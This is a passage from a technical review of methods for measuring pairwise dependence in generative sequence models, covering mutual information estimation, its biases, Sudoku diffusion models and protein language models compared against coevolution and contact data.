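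Proteins and text have no second strand. Thorstenson tested the autoregressive protein model ProGen2-xlarge with a version of the Jacobian that compares internal activations instead of logits. Only 5.6 percent of the top-scoring pairs were real contacts, compared with 73 percent for a version of ESM-2 on the same proteins. The models also differ in other ways, so Thorstenson treats reading direction as associated with the gap, not as its proven cause. *Efficient generative modeling of protein sequences using simple autoregressive models* instead calculates effective couplings between positions from an autoregressive model, then applies the norm and APC to those couplings.

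### Getting by with fewer passes

Most of the brute-force computation comes from trying every token. *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (Ringel, Ali and Romano, 2026) tries only one token per position, drawn from the model's own marginal. It then measures how much the prediction changes at every other hidden position, using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. A complete matrix takes one pass per hidden position plus a base pass, or 101 passes for 100 hidden positions.

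The intended quantity is the average change over all tokens the model might draw. It is 0.4 for the balanced pair and 0.002 for the lopsided pair, so the two rank in the same order as they do under mutual information. A single draw gives only a rough estimate of this average. For the lopsided pair, it would give 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 0.98 in the remaining one.

Ringel and colleagues deal with this noise by training a small network on about 500,000 such matrices. The network learns to predict the average because it is trained to minimise squared error, and it then produces the whole matrix in one pass. Generating the training data took 3.5 hours on eight H200 processors, and training took another 95 minutes. Wang and colleagues' trained predictor of mutual information serves the same purpose.

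Ringel and colleagues describe their matrix as generally asymmetric. But if all the predictions came from one joint distribution, the average change would equal ½ Σ |p(x, y) − p(x) p(y)| in both directions. Any asymmetry that remains after enough draws must therefore come from predictions that are inconsistent with a single joint distribution.

Thorstenson's alternative also needs only one pass. It averages the maps of ten attention heads, the parts of a network that determine how much each position draws on every other. On ESM-2 models, this was typically 150 to 1,600 times faster than the Jacobian, depending on model size. However, the method uses known contacts from ten proteins to choose the heads, so it does not measure the model's predictions alone.

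Azangulov, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Conditional Independence Testing*, give up the full map and test positions in groups. Their aim is to find blanks that a model can safely fill at the same time. With four blanks, numbered from the most to the least confident prediction, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a candidate token for each blank from its marginal.
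2. Write the candidates into blanks 1 and 2 together, run the model, and see how much the predictions for blanks 3 and 4 change. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probabilities. Drop any blank whose prediction changes by more than a set threshold.
3. Restore the blanks, write the candidates into 1 and 3, and test 2 and 4 in the same way, leaving out any blank already dropped.

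If no blank is dropped early, every pair of blanks is split by at least one test. For larger numbers of blanks, the method writes each blank's index in binary and splits the blanks by one digit per test. Any two indices differ in at least one digit, so about log₂ N tests are enough for N blanks.

| Method | Passes | Sudoku, 81 cells | Protein, 100 residues | Text, 100 blanks, 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
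| Brute-force mutual information | 1 + N\|V\| | 730 | 2,001 | 10,000,001 |
| Categorical Jacobian | 1 + N(\|V\| − 1) | 649 | 1,901 | 9,999,901 |
| One drawn token per position | 1 + N | 82 | 101 | 101 |
| Group testing | 1 + log₂ N, rounded up | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The eight passes give a set of blanks that seem not to affect one another, but no score for each pair. When a prediction changes, the test does not show which of the newly filled-in tokens caused the change. It also tries only the candidate tokens, so it may miss a dependence between two blanks that other tokens would have revealed.

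Group testing also assumes what Azangulov and colleagues call independence stability, which means that if a group of tokens does not change a prediction, no smaller part of the group changes it either. The assumption fails when one token makes a word more likely and another makes it less likely by the same amount. The pair then passes the test even though each token affects the prediction on its own.

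On the other hand, a group test can detect some dependence that a pairwise map misses. In Tulsiani's example of three bits with an even number of ones, revealing one bit doesn't change the probabilities of the other two, but revealing two determines the third. Ringel and colleagues looked for such effects in text by revealing up to six tokens at once. The joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects in fewer than 6 percent of cases. However, they chose the positions at random, and most randomly chosen positions in a text depend little on each other, so the result is weak evidence about positions that a rule links.

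## What can be learned from finished outputs alone?

Researchers can also measure dependence without access to a model's probabilities, even if the model returns only finished text or sequences. They draw many outputs, count how often each combination of tokens occurs at two positions, and put the observed frequencies into the formula for mutual information. The result reflects both the model and its sampling procedure, the method for choosing tokens from the predicted probabilities.

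If n(a, b) of the N outputs have token a at one position and token b at the other, and n(a) and n(b) are the separate counts, the estimate is

Î = Σ (n(a, b)/N) ln [ N n(a, b) / (n(a) n(b)) ]

The same outputs can be used to measure dependence between every pair of positions, but generating them can take a lot of computation. A masked model that fills one cell at a time needs 81 forward passes for each Sudoku grid, so 1,000 grids take 81,000 passes, compared with 730 for the brute-force calculation.

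The counts also show directly whether the outputs follow a rule. If two peers were independent, about 111 of 1,000 grids would have the same digit in both. If none of the 1,000 do, the true rate of such matches is below 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

### Why counting overestimates dependence

Even when two positions are independent, the frequencies in a finite sample usually deviate from independence by chance. The formula counts these deviations as dependence, so the estimate is too high on average.

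The size of this bias follows from the entropies. Let p(x) be the true probability of a token and p̂(x) its observed frequency. The estimated entropy is then

−Σ p̂ ln p̂ = −Σ p̂ ln p − Σ p̂ ln(p̂/p)

On average, the first term on the right equals the true entropy. The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and true distributions. It is never negative, so subtracting it makes the estimated entropy too low. For large samples it is about Σ (p̂ − p)²/2p, and (p̂ − p)² averages p(1 − p)/N. With m possible tokens, the average shortfall is

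Σ (1 − p)/2N = (m − 1)/2N

Mutual information is H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y). With K tokens at each position, the two separate entropies are each too low by (K − 1)/2N, and the joint entropy, with K² combinations, is too low by (K² − 1)/2N. The formula subtracts the joint entropy, so the estimate of mutual information is too high by

[(K² − 1) − 2(K − 1)]/2N = (K − 1)²/2N nats

With 1,000 outputs, the bias in estimated mutual information is 0.032 nats for nine digits and about 0.18 nats for 20 amino acids. The bias is slightly smaller for Sudoku peers, at 55/(2N) for N outputs, because only 72 digit pairs are possible.

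| Relation between two Sudoku cells | Exact MI | Average estimate, 1,000 grids | Average estimate, 10,000 grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers | 0.118 | 0.145 | 0.121 |
| Not peers, same band or stack | 0.0138 | 0.046 | 0.017 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.032 | 0.003 |

With 1,000 grids, the rules still stand out clearly, but the average score for two independent cells is more than twice the true score for indirectly linked cells.

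The bias formula fails when most combinations occur rarely or never. A counting estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the sample size, as Zabarianska, Kholkin and colleagues (2026) note in *Discrete Bridges for Mutual Information Estimation*. Large vocabularies can push it to that limit. If 1,000 texts have 1,000 different tokens at each of two positions, every observed pair is unique and the estimate is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, even if the positions are independent.

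### Telling dependence from chance

If two positions are independent and the sample is large, 2NÎ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (K − 1)² degrees of freedom. Its mean is (K − 1)², which gives the same bias as before. With 1,000 Sudoku grids, only 5 percent of independent pairs of cells should have Î above 0.042 nats.

A map of all 3,240 pairs needs a stricter threshold, because about 73 of the 1,458 independent pairs would pass the 5 percent test by chance. Dividing the 5 percent by 3,240 raises the threshold to 0.061 nats. Peers still pass easily, but most indirectly linked pairs fail. With 5,000 grids, the threshold drops to 0.012 nats and nearly all the indirectly linked pairs pass.

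The chi-square approximation needs every combination to be expected at least a few times. With 1,000 protein sequences and 400 combinations of amino acids, the average is only 2.5. A shuffling test avoids this problem:

1. Compute Î from the outputs.
2. Shuffle the tokens at one of the two positions among the outputs. This keeps the counts at each position but breaks any link between them.
3. Compute the score again, and repeat many times.
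4. Add one to the number of shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, and divide by the number of shuffles plus one. The result is the p-value, the probability of so high a score by chance.

With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 1,000. The stricter Sudoku threshold is 1 in 64,800, so reaching it would take at least 64,799 shuffles per pair.

One simple way to correct the bias in Î is to subtract the average shuffled score, which also estimates the bias for independent positions. Another is to subtract (m_xy − m_x − m_y + 1)/2N, where m_xy is the number of different pairs observed and m_x and m_y are the numbers of different tokens observed at each position. Halving the sample doubles the bias, so a third method cancels it by doubling the full-sample estimate and subtracting the average estimate from the two halves. These corrections remove the average error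 but not the random scatter, so some corrected scores will be negative.

Both tests assume that the outputs are independent of one another. This holds for separate runs of a model with the same input, but not for natural proteins, many of which share recent ancestors.

### Dependence between large groups of positions

When X and Y are whole groups of positions, such as the two halves of a text, counting can't reliably estimate their mutual information because almost no combination occurs twice. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to estimate it.

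MINE, which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a network f to give high scores to real pairs (x, y) and low scores to pairs matched at random. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, describe the quantity that it maximises:

average of f over real pairs − ln(average of e^f over random pairs)

This quantity never exceeds the true mutual information if the averages are exact. For two Sudoku peers, the best f gives a score of ln(9/8) to any two different digits and an extremely low score to matching digits. The first term is then ln(9/8). In the second term, eight-ninths of the random pairs contribute 9/8 each and the rest contribute almost nothing, so the average is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The result is 0.118 nats, which is the true mutual information.

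The second average is hard to estimate because a very rare pair with a very high score can dominate it yet be missing from the sample. McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples. They also proved a limit for any method that estimates a lower bound on mutual information from N samples. If the estimate is below the true value with at least 99 percent probability for every distribution, then it is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with at least 96 percent probability.

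We cannot tell from a sample how many rare tokens exist. If we replace the rare part of a distribution with a few times N² equally likely tokens, a sample of N will probably contain none of these twice. The pattern of repeats then looks the same as before, but the entropy is now at most about 2 ln N plus a constant. Guaranteeing that the entropy is at least 100 nats would therefore take more than 10²⁰ samples.

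This limit hardly matters for a pairwise map. Two Sudoku cells can share at most 2.2 nats of information, two amino acids 3.0, and two tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 at most 11.5. The limit applies to guaranteed lower bounds, so an estimator without such a guarantee may still be accurate for larger values.

Foresti, Franzese and Michiardi (2025), in *INFO-SEDD*, use a masked diffusion model as such an estimator. They train it on X and Y joined into one sequence, then proceed as follows:

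1. Take a real pair and hide a random share of its tokens.
2. For each hidden token in X, compare two predictions, one made with the visible tokens of both X and Y, the other with all of Y hidden. The difference is essentially a Kullback–Leibler divergence.
3. Do the same for the hidden tokens in Y, with all of X hidden for the second prediction.
4. Average the weighted differences over many pairs and levels of hiding.

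One network is enough because hiding all of Y turns a prediction from the joint distribution into a prediction for X alone. If X and Y are single positions, the average works out to the mean of the dependence from X to Y and the dependence from Y to X. The brute-force score, averaged over both directions, differs only in that the tokens written in come from the model's own marginals instead of real examples. So the method can measure a pretrained masked model, or a new network can be trained on the finished outputs of a model whose probabilities are unavailable.

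Zabarianska and colleagues' method, DBMI, trains a network to turn X into Y through a series of small random changes. The network learns to do this for both real and shuffled pairs, with a switch indicating the kind of pair. The mutual information is the divergence between its real-pair and shuffled-pair predictions for the next step, summed over all the steps.

Foresti, Franzese and Michiardi (2026), in *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion*, and Zabarianska and colleagues both tested their methods on artificial data with known mutual information. The first group used 100,000 training samples, and the second used 10,000, or 100,000 for images.

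| Test | True MI | New method | MINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFO-SEDD, 10 tokens in each group | 10 | 9.92 | 10.21 |
| INFO-SEDD, 50 tokens in each group | 50 | 47.77 | 7.21 |
| DBMI, 2 tokens in each group | 3.38 | 3.40 | 3.23 |
| DBMI, 50 tokens in each group | 85.47 | 79.30 | 8.75 |
| DBMI, images of 32 × 32 pixels | 1 | 0.504 | 0.0 |
| DBMI, images of 32 × 32 pixels | 8 | 8.447 | 3.776 |

The new methods are far better at estimating large values of mutual information, but DBMI missed half of the information when the true value was 1 nat, and Sudoku peers share only 0.118 nats. INFO-SEDD has done better with small values. For DNA sequences labelled human or worm, where the mutual information cannot exceed 0.69 nats, estimates from one version closely followed a reference computed from a classifier's accuracy. For single pairs with few possible tokens, though, counting is simpler and its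 errors are better understood.

INFO-SEDD is more useful for finding which stretch of a sequence matters. Foresti and colleagues slid a window along plant DNA, hid everything outside it, and measured the mutual information between the window and a label for whether the sequence was a promoter, a region that helps switch on a gene. They used the same trained model for every window. The mutual information rose where the window covered the TATA box, a known promoter signal.

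### Comparing generated proteins with natural ones

Protein researchers have long used finished outputs to test generative models. They usually compare covariances instead of mutual information. For amino acids a and b at positions i and j, the covariance is

C_ij(a, b) = f_ij(a, b) − f_i(a) f_j(b)

where f_ij is the observed frequency of the pair and f_i and f_j are the separate frequencies. The usual summary is the correlation between the covariances of generated and natural sequences. Covariances have a sign, so this test catches a model that has a rule backwards. For the model that always writes "New Angeles" or "Los York", the correlation with the correct covariances is −1, though its mutual information is right. However, a correlation ignores overall size, so a model in which every covariance is half as large as it should be would still score 1.

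*Generative Capacity of Probabilistic Protein Sequence Models* (McGee, Novinger and colleagues, 2020) found partly this fault in variational autoencoders, networks that generate sequences from a short list of hidden numbers. Two autoencoders trained on a million artificial sequences from a Potts model reached correlations of 0.90 and 0.92, but their covariances were too small. A newly fitted Potts model reached 0.99. On natural kinases, a large family of enzymes, the Potts model reached only 0.88. But the correlation between two separate samples of about 10,000 natural sequences was itself only about 0.87, so this test could not have shown that a better model was better.

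They also compared longer combinations with a score called r₂₀. For each of 3,000 randomly chosen sets of positions, they took the 20 most common combinations of amino acids in the natural sequences and correlated their frequencies with those in the generated ones. The score is the average of these correlations. For sets of ten positions, the autoencoders scored only about 0.4 and 0.5 on the artificial data, so good agreement on pairs did not carry over to larger groups.

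Shared ancestry can reverse the ranking of models. In an earlier study, MSA Transformer, a masked model that reads many related proteins at once, scored higher on r₂₀ than the Potts model. Khatri, Levy and Haldane (2025), in *Phylogenetic Corrections and Higher-Order Sequence Statistics in Protein Families*, traced this to the Potts software, which had removed close relatives from its training data while the test data still contained them. When they treated both datasets the same way, the Potts model scored higher, whether they kept the close relatives or removed them.

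The bias from counting can also distort these comparisons. *Training-Free Generation of Protein Sequences from Small Family Alignments via Stochastic Attention* (Varner, 2026) compared the mutual information of 150 generated sequences per family with that of the natural ones. The baseline was a profile hidden Markov model, which Varner describes as modelling only position-independent frequencies. The correlation between its scores and the natural ones should therefore be near zero, but it reached 0.83 in one family. This is probably because the bias raises scores more at variable positions in both sets, even without dependence. With 150 sequences, the bias is 0.013 nats for two positions with three amino acids each and 0.27 nats for two with ten each.

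The same problem affects Varner's result for the protein kinase family, which had only 37 natural sequences. A Potts model reached a correlation of 0.95 for this family, and Varner takes this as a sign that 37 sequences were enough to measure the dependence. But the model's outputs stayed close to the natural sequences, so it could have copied their chance patterns too.

The meaning of a good match depends on how the model was trained. Potts models are fitted to reproduce the pair frequencies of their training data (*Modeling Protein Evolution with Generative Models*, 2026), so a match mainly shows that the fit succeeded. A match is stronger evidence for models with other training goals. In *Fast uncovering of protein sequence diversity from structure*, Silva, Meynard-Piganeau and colleagues (2024) tested ESM-IF1, which designs sequences for a given protein structure, and found a median correlation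 of 0.31, compared with 0.53 for their own model, which had trained on whole families. ESM-IF1's outputs clustered around a single sequence, which left little variation to measure.

Models with very different sets of direct links can produce nearly the same pair frequencies, so even an excellent match leaves much undetermined. In *Expanding functional protein sequence space using high entropy generative models*, Netti, Hinds and colleagues (2026) fitted four Potts-type models to one enzyme family. All four matched the pair frequencies with correlations of 0.93 or 0.94, although one used every possible coupling and two used about 3 percent of them. All four produced working enzymes. Their entropies ranged from 113 to 150 nats, so the broadest model effectively covers about 10¹⁶ times as many sequences as the narrowest.

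### When outputs and probabilities disagree

Counting and the brute-force calculation should give the same map, apart from sampling error, if the model's predictions all fit one joint distribution, the sampler draws from that distribution without altering it, and both methods start from the same visible tokens. An autoregressive model sampled from its unaltered probabilities automatically meets the first two conditions. A masked model whose predictions fit one joint distribution meets the second if it fills one position at a time.

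Filling several positions at once breaks the second condition. In the "New York" example, filling both blanks in the same step lowers the mutual information from 0.693 nats to zero. If the sampler fills both at once in half of all runs, three-quarters of the pairs are correct and the mutual information is 0.131 nats. A low count may therefore be caused by the sampler, even if the model has learned the rule.

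Samplers can also exaggerate a rule. Many use a low temperature, which sharpens the model's probabilities. Suppose a model matches the two city words nine times in ten, which gives mutual information of 0.368 nats. At a temperature of 0.5, the sampler squares each probability and rescales, so the words match 98.8 percent of the time and the mutual information rises to 0.627 nats. If the sampler always takes the most likely token, every output is the same and the mutual information is zero. If a program discards invalid Sudoku grids before anyone sees them, the remaining grids will follow every rule, whatever the model has learned.

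The outputs of models that generate by repeatedly hiding and refilling tokens may not settle into the expected distribution. Khatri and colleagues had MSA Transformer generate new sequences from a set it had already generated. The new sequences did not reproduce the higher-order frequencies of the first set. Other generation procedures and settings gave similar results.

The categorical Jacobian depends on the visible tokens, so its map for one partly filled Sudoku board must be compared with counts from many completions of that same board. Pooling outputs from different boards or prompts mixes their distributions, which can create dependence that none of them has separately. Even under ideal conditions, the map may differ from the counts, because the counts include indirect dependence.

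## Has a Sudoku model been shown to hold the rules?

Wang and colleagues computed dependence maps for a generative model of Sudoku and concluded that it had learned the row, column and box rules by itself, but they give little evidence for this. Other studies show more convincingly that a network can learn the rules, but they examined different models and mostly used other methods.

### A network that predicts the whole map

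The masked diffusion model has 4,158,346 parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned from 100,000 randomly generated puzzles. Computing its map by brute force takes nine forward passes per empty cell, so Wang and colleagues froze the model and trained a second network, with 99,969 parameters, to predict the map.

This predictor takes as input the model's hidden states, the numbers that one of its last layers holds for each cell. Its output is a symmetric table with a score for every pair of cells. A single pass through the model is then enough to produce both the marginals and an estimated map. Training works as follows:

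1. Take a completed grid and hide a random share of its cells.
2. Compute the brute-force map M for this board. With 40 hidden cells, this takes 361 passes.
3. Let the predictor estimate the map from the hidden states. Call the estimate Î.
4. Adjust the predictor to reduce the squared error, summed over pairs of hidden cells:

L = Σ (M_ij − Î_ij)²

Training ran for ten passes through the data. The table is symmetric, so it cannot show whether the dependence from i to j differs from the dependence from j to i. If the two brute-force scores differ, the predictor can at best give their average.

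A small squared error would not mean much by itself, because most pairs have low scores. On the exact map of an empty grid, a predictor that gave every pair 0.034 nats would have a typical error of only 0.049 nats, yet it would contain no information about the rules. Wang and colleagues do not report the error of their predictor, which they call "far from perfect". They also do not test whether it uses the hidden states or has only memorised an average map.

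### One board, one pair

The only evidence that the map follows the rules is one illustration, the partly filled board mentioned earlier, where two highlighted cells in the bottom row share 0.44 nats. Wang and colleagues say the map shows strong dependencies "aligned with Sudoku constraints", but they don't score how well it matches the 810 true constraints, for this board or any other.

Two cells chosen at random are peers one time in four, so a single high-scoring pair of peers could easily occur in a map unrelated to the rules. Of the 810 constraints, 324 are between cells in the same row, 324 are between cells in the same column, and 162 are between cells that share only a box. The two highlighted cells are in the same row, so they provide no evidence about the column and box rules.

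The value of 0.44 nats also does not show whether the model applied the row rule here. The comparison with a perfect model leaves two possibilities. The model may have split the probability between the two cells at least as unevenly as 84 to 16, the split with an entropy of 0.44 nats. Or it may have put the probability that one of the two cells held the 1 below 100%, in which case it had not fully applied the rule.

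### Using the map to fill several cells at once

Wang and colleagues also used the predicted map to speed up generation, which tests the map indirectly. The mutual information between two positions measures the error a masked model introduces by filling both at once. If the marginals are right, it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true joint distribution and the one the model samples from.

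An experiment by Zhang, Schwing and Zhao (2025), in *Variational Masked Diffusion Models*, illustrates this. They trained a masked model on pairs of digits. With probability p, the second digit was one more than the first (with 0 following 9), and otherwise it was one of the other nine digits. The mutual information in the table follows from this definition, and they measured the divergence when the model filled both positions at once.

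| p | Mutual information, in nats | Measured divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.154 | 0.155 |
| 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.516 |
| 0.7 | 1.033 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 2.303 | 2.31 |

A good map should therefore identify the cells that a model can safely fill together. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues works as follows:

1. Run the model and sort the empty cells by entropy, with the most certain first.
2. Set a budget, such as 0.3 nats.
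3. Go through the cells in order. The cost of a cell is its entropy plus a penalty, which is a constant λ times the sum of its predicted mutual information with the cells already selected.
4. If the cost fits the remaining budget, select the cell and subtract the cost.
5. Fill all the selected cells from their marginals, then start again.

They compared this with three alternatives on 1,000 unseen hard puzzles. One fills a single cell per pass, and another fills a fixed number. The third, EB-Sampler, uses entropies alone to decide how many cells to fill. The standard errors below are calculated from the solve rates and the number of puzzles.

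| Method | Average passes | Puzzles solved | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell per pass | 53.9 | 61.6% | 1.5 |
| MI-guided, budget 0.3 | 15.2 | 63.6% | 1.5 |
| Entropy rule, budget 0.2 | 15.3 | 61.0% | 1.5 |
| Four cells per pass | 14.9 | 52.4% | 1.6 |
| MI-guided, budget 0.6 | 9.7 | 56.2% | 1.6 |
| Entropy rule, budget 0.5 | 9.9 | 51.2% | 1.6 |
| Seven cells per pass | 9.0 | 36.8% | 1.5 |

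The difference between two of these rates has a standard error of about 2.2 points. At around 15 passes, the MI-guided method beats filling a fixed number of cells by 11.2 points, far more than noise would explain. Its leads over the entropy rule (2.6 points) and over filling one cell at a time (2.0 points) are small enough that they could be noise. At around 10 passes, it leads the entropy rule by 5.0 points, or 2.2 standard errors, which is fairly unlikely by chance.

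These figures are calculated as if each method were tested on different puzzles. All the methods were tested on the same set, so a puzzle-by-puzzle comparison could be more precise. For example, the 2.0-point lead would be significant if the two methods' results differed on no more than about 100 puzzles, but the paper reports only totals. The standard errors also leave out variation between training runs, because there was only one model and one predictor.

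The rates may also come from fewer than 1,000 puzzles. All seven are multiples of 0.2 percent, which is certain with 500 puzzles but would happen by chance only about once in 128 times with 1,000. With 500 puzzles, the 5.0-point lead would shrink to 1.6 standard errors.

The comparison with the entropy rule matters most for judging the map, because both methods already avoid uncertain cells. But it tests only the map's weaker scores. The algorithm can fill two cells at once only if their entropies add up to no more than the budget. Their mutual information can't exceed the smaller entropy, so it is at most half the budget, which is 0.15 nats for a budget of 0.3 and 0.3 nats for a budget of 0.6. The two cells in the illustration have a mutual information of 0.44 nats, so their entropies add up to at least 0.88 nats. Even the larger budget would not allow the algorithm to fill both at once,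 regardless of the map's score for them.

A cleaner test would run the same algorithm with λ set to zero and adjust the budget to give the same number of passes. Any difference would then be due to the map. EB-Sampler is a separate algorithm with its own budget, so the 5.0-point lead could partly reflect other differences between the two algorithms.

### Why a model that knows the rules can fail

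The model failed on more than a third of the puzzles even with the best method, but this does not show that it lacks the rules. When it filled one cell at a time, it had about 54 cells to fill, and a wrong digit stayed in place. If every digit had the same independent chance of being right, a solve rate of 61.6 percent would require 99.1 percent accuracy per digit.

The order in which a model fills the cells can also greatly change how many puzzles it solves. Zhang and colleagues tested a masked diffusion model with 5.5 million parameters, allowing it 20 passes per puzzle. It solved 20.4 percent of the puzzles when it kept the digits with the highest probability, and 91.1 percent when it kept those with the largest lead over the second most likely digit. Both tests used the same network, so the dependence map for any given board would have been the same.

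They then trained a model whose predictions also depend on 128 random numbers, drawn once for the whole grid. The model still fills the cells independently given these numbers, but because all the cells share them, digits filled in the same pass can depend on each other. With the second filling order, this model solved 96.9 percent of the puzzles in five passes, compared with 36.2 percent for the ordinary model. The ordinary model did much better with more passes, so much of its failure at five came from filling dependent cells together.

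A model's score also depends on how hard the puzzles are. In a comparison by Defresne and colleagues, another diffusion model solved at least 99 percent of puzzles that averaged 34 clues but only 0.2 percent of puzzles with 17, although the rules are the same. Defresne and colleagues distinguish learning the rules from learning to reason with them, and suspect that ordinary neural networks struggle mainly with the reasoning.

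Part of this reasoning appears to take place in the cells that are still empty. In an ordinary masked model, the computation for one hidden cell can use intermediate results from all the others. In *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, He, Welleck and Fried (2026) trained a version in which the computation for each hidden cell could use only the visible cells. It solved 68.1 percent of the Sudoku puzzles, compared with 80.2 percent for the ordinary model. A dependence map would not show the computation in empty cells, because it only measures how a prediction changes once another cell has a digit. However, He and colleagues note that the hidden cells also give the network extra capacity, so reasoning about their contents may not explain the whole gap.

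### How a network stores the rules

Kniazev and Fijalkow used probes to look for the rules inside an autoregressive Sudoku model. Besides the probes for whether a digit was already present in a row, column or box, they trained one for each cell and digit to predict whether the digit could still go in that cell. These probes were also perfect in the middle layers.

Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the average cosines between probes for the same digit in different cells, next to the exact mutual information on an empty grid. The probes are from the sixth of the model's eight layers.

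| Relation between the two cells | Cosine between probes | Exact MI, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Same box, and same row or column | 0.65–0.66 | 0.118 |
| Same row, column or box only | 0.33–0.34 | 0.118 |
| Not peers, same band or stack | 0.05–0.06 | 0.0138 |
| Neither | −0.02 | 0 |

The measured cosines are very close to what they would be if the direction for each cell were the sum of three orthogonal directions of equal length, one each for its row, column and box. Two cells that share one of these groups would then have a cosine of 1/3, and two that share a row and a box would have a cosine of 2/3. The model therefore seems to organise the rules around the 27 rows, columns and boxes rather than around 810 separate constraints between cells. A dependence map could not reveal this, because all peers have the same score on an empty grid.

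Kniazev and Fijalkow also found attention heads that apply the rules. These heads concentrate on particular rows, columns or boxes and lower the logits of digits already present there. To test three of them, Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced each head's output with its average over many puzzles. The logits of illegal digits in the head's region rose by 0.94 to 1.69, which multiplies their odds relative to unaffected digits by 2.6 to 5.4. The logits of illegal digits fell slightly in a comparable region that the head did not cover.

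In the last layer, they found 91 neurons that respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. On boards with two such cells, they disabled the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill. The probability of the correct digit in that cell fell by 59 percentage points, while the logit for the other cell rose slightly.

These experiments provide causal evidence that the network uses the rules, but only for one model, which was trained on a solver's step-by-step solutions. Wang and colleagues' model was not, so it may work differently. Applying both methods to the same network would show whether a rule-like map reliably accompanies this kind of internal structure.

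### Rules or copies?

A model could also produce valid grids by copying its training data. Suppose a model had memorised 100,000 randomly chosen valid grids and reproduced each with equal probability. On an empty board, its dependence map would be almost identical to the perfect model's. Peers would still score 0.118 nats, and independent cells would score 0.0003 on average.

Each clue in a new puzzle rules out about eight-ninths of the grids a model has memorised, so six clues would usually leave none for it to copy. Wang and colleagues' model solved most of its unseen puzzles, which had about 27 clues on average. If the solutions were also new, the model cannot have been merely copying. The solve rate is better evidence than the map on whether the model was copying.

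The two-clocks study by Wang and colleagues measured when diffusion models begin to follow a rule and when they begin to copy training examples. In its main experiments, on binary patterns, the number of training steps before copying began was nearly proportional to the number of training examples and hardly depended on the rule. Harder rules took longer to learn, so a model trained on too few examples could start copying before it learned the rule.

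For 6 × 6 Sudoku, the result also depended on how the digits were encoded. When each digit was a single number, the model first learned to produce new valid grids and much later began to reproduce training grids. The model copied much less over the same number of steps when each digit had its own channel. A high rate of valid outputs is therefore evidence of learned rules only if most of those outputs are new.

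McDonald and Bartlett (2026), in *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models*, made this check for full-size Sudoku. Their diffusion model has 25.6 million parameters and generates a grid by removing random noise from a numerical code for it. They trained it on 10 million grids, of which 500,883 were valid. The others nearly always had correct rows, but their columns and boxes followed no rule. Each grid was labeled valid or invalid so that generation could later be biased toward valid grids.

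Of 1,000 generated grids, 869 were valid. McDonald and Bartlett compared the outputs with a randomly chosen half of the valid training grids and found no exact match. If 1 percent of the outputs had been copies of valid training grids, about five should have matched. The closest valid output differed from every grid in that half in at least 39 of its 81 cells. This test would miss a copy with its digits renamed, because consistently replacing each digit with a different one changes all 81 cells but keeps the grid valid.

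Checking whole grids can also detect failures that would barely change a dependence map. A single wrong digit in an otherwise valid grid clashes with two or three other cells. If 13 percent of grids had three clashes each, spread evenly over all peer pairs, each pair would clash in only about 0.05 percent of grids. Its mutual information would be about 0.115 nats instead of 0.118, so the map would look nearly perfect even though 13 percent of the grids were invalid.

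McDonald and Bartlett's model also generates a validity label for each of its grids, but the label was unreliable. In one sampling mode, the model labelled more than 90 percent of its grids valid when only about 60 percent were.

A model can learn the rules and still produce some valid grids more often than others, whereas the exact map treats all valid grids as equally likely. McDonald and Bartlett generated 3,000 valid 4 × 4 grids with a smaller model. Only 288 distinct valid grids exist, so uniform sampling would produce each about 10 times. The model produced all but one of them, some as many as 25 times, and the counts varied more than chance would explain. A small deviation from the exact scores may therefore reflect uneven sampling rather than a missing rule.

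### Recovering the rules explicitly

Defresne and colleagues give the most complete demonstration. Their network has about 22,000 parameters, outputs a table of penalties for every pair of cells, and learned from only 100 solved grids in a few minutes. To turn the penalties into strict rules, they went through them from largest to smallest, prohibited each combination of digits that did not occur in any training grid, and stopped when the prohibitions began to contradict each other. This recovered all 810 constraints and no others.

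The learned penalties were needed to distinguish forbidden digit combinations from those missing from the training grids by chance. In 100 random grids, about 29 percent of the allowed combinations for two independent cells never occur, so prohibiting every missing combination would have created many false rules.

Defresne and colleagues gave the penalties to a separate program that searches for the best solution, and it solved all 1,000 test puzzles with 17 clues. With the exact rules and an exact solver, the method will solve any valid Sudoku, given enough computing time. This guarantee doesn't depend on how well the test set represents other puzzles, and neither a dependence map nor a solve rate can provide it.

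However, Defresne and colleagues built part of the answer into their network, which can express only rules between two cells and receives the coordinates of both. A penalty in its table is a direct link between those cells, whereas a dependence map also includes indirect effects through other cells. The masked diffusion models have no such table to inspect. The 810 recovered constraints therefore show that a network can learn the rules from examples, but not that Wang and colleagues' model did.

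## What do the measurements show about protein models?

The closest thing a protein has to Sudoku's list of 810 constraints is its folded structure. Laboratories can measure this structure to see which residues are in contact. Biologists were comparing tables of pairwise dependence with these structures before protein language models existed, and the problems they ran into also affect the dependence maps made from those models.

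### Why residues in contact vary together

Proteins in the same family descend from a common ancestor. Their sequences drift apart over time, but they mostly keep the same fold. Suppose a positively charged residue touches a negatively charged one. A mutation that makes the negative residue positive would push the two apart and could destabilise the protein, so it is likely to persist only if another mutation makes the originally positive residue negative. Across the family, the two positions will then usually have opposite charges, although either may be the positive one. Biologists call these linked changes coevolution.

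They detect it by arranging the family in an alignment, a table with one row for each protein and one column for each position. They count how often each pair of amino acids occurs in two columns and compute the mutual information, as one would for a model's finished outputs. But this score includes indirect dependence. If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C tend to vary together even if they are far apart, like the first and third of the copied coins.

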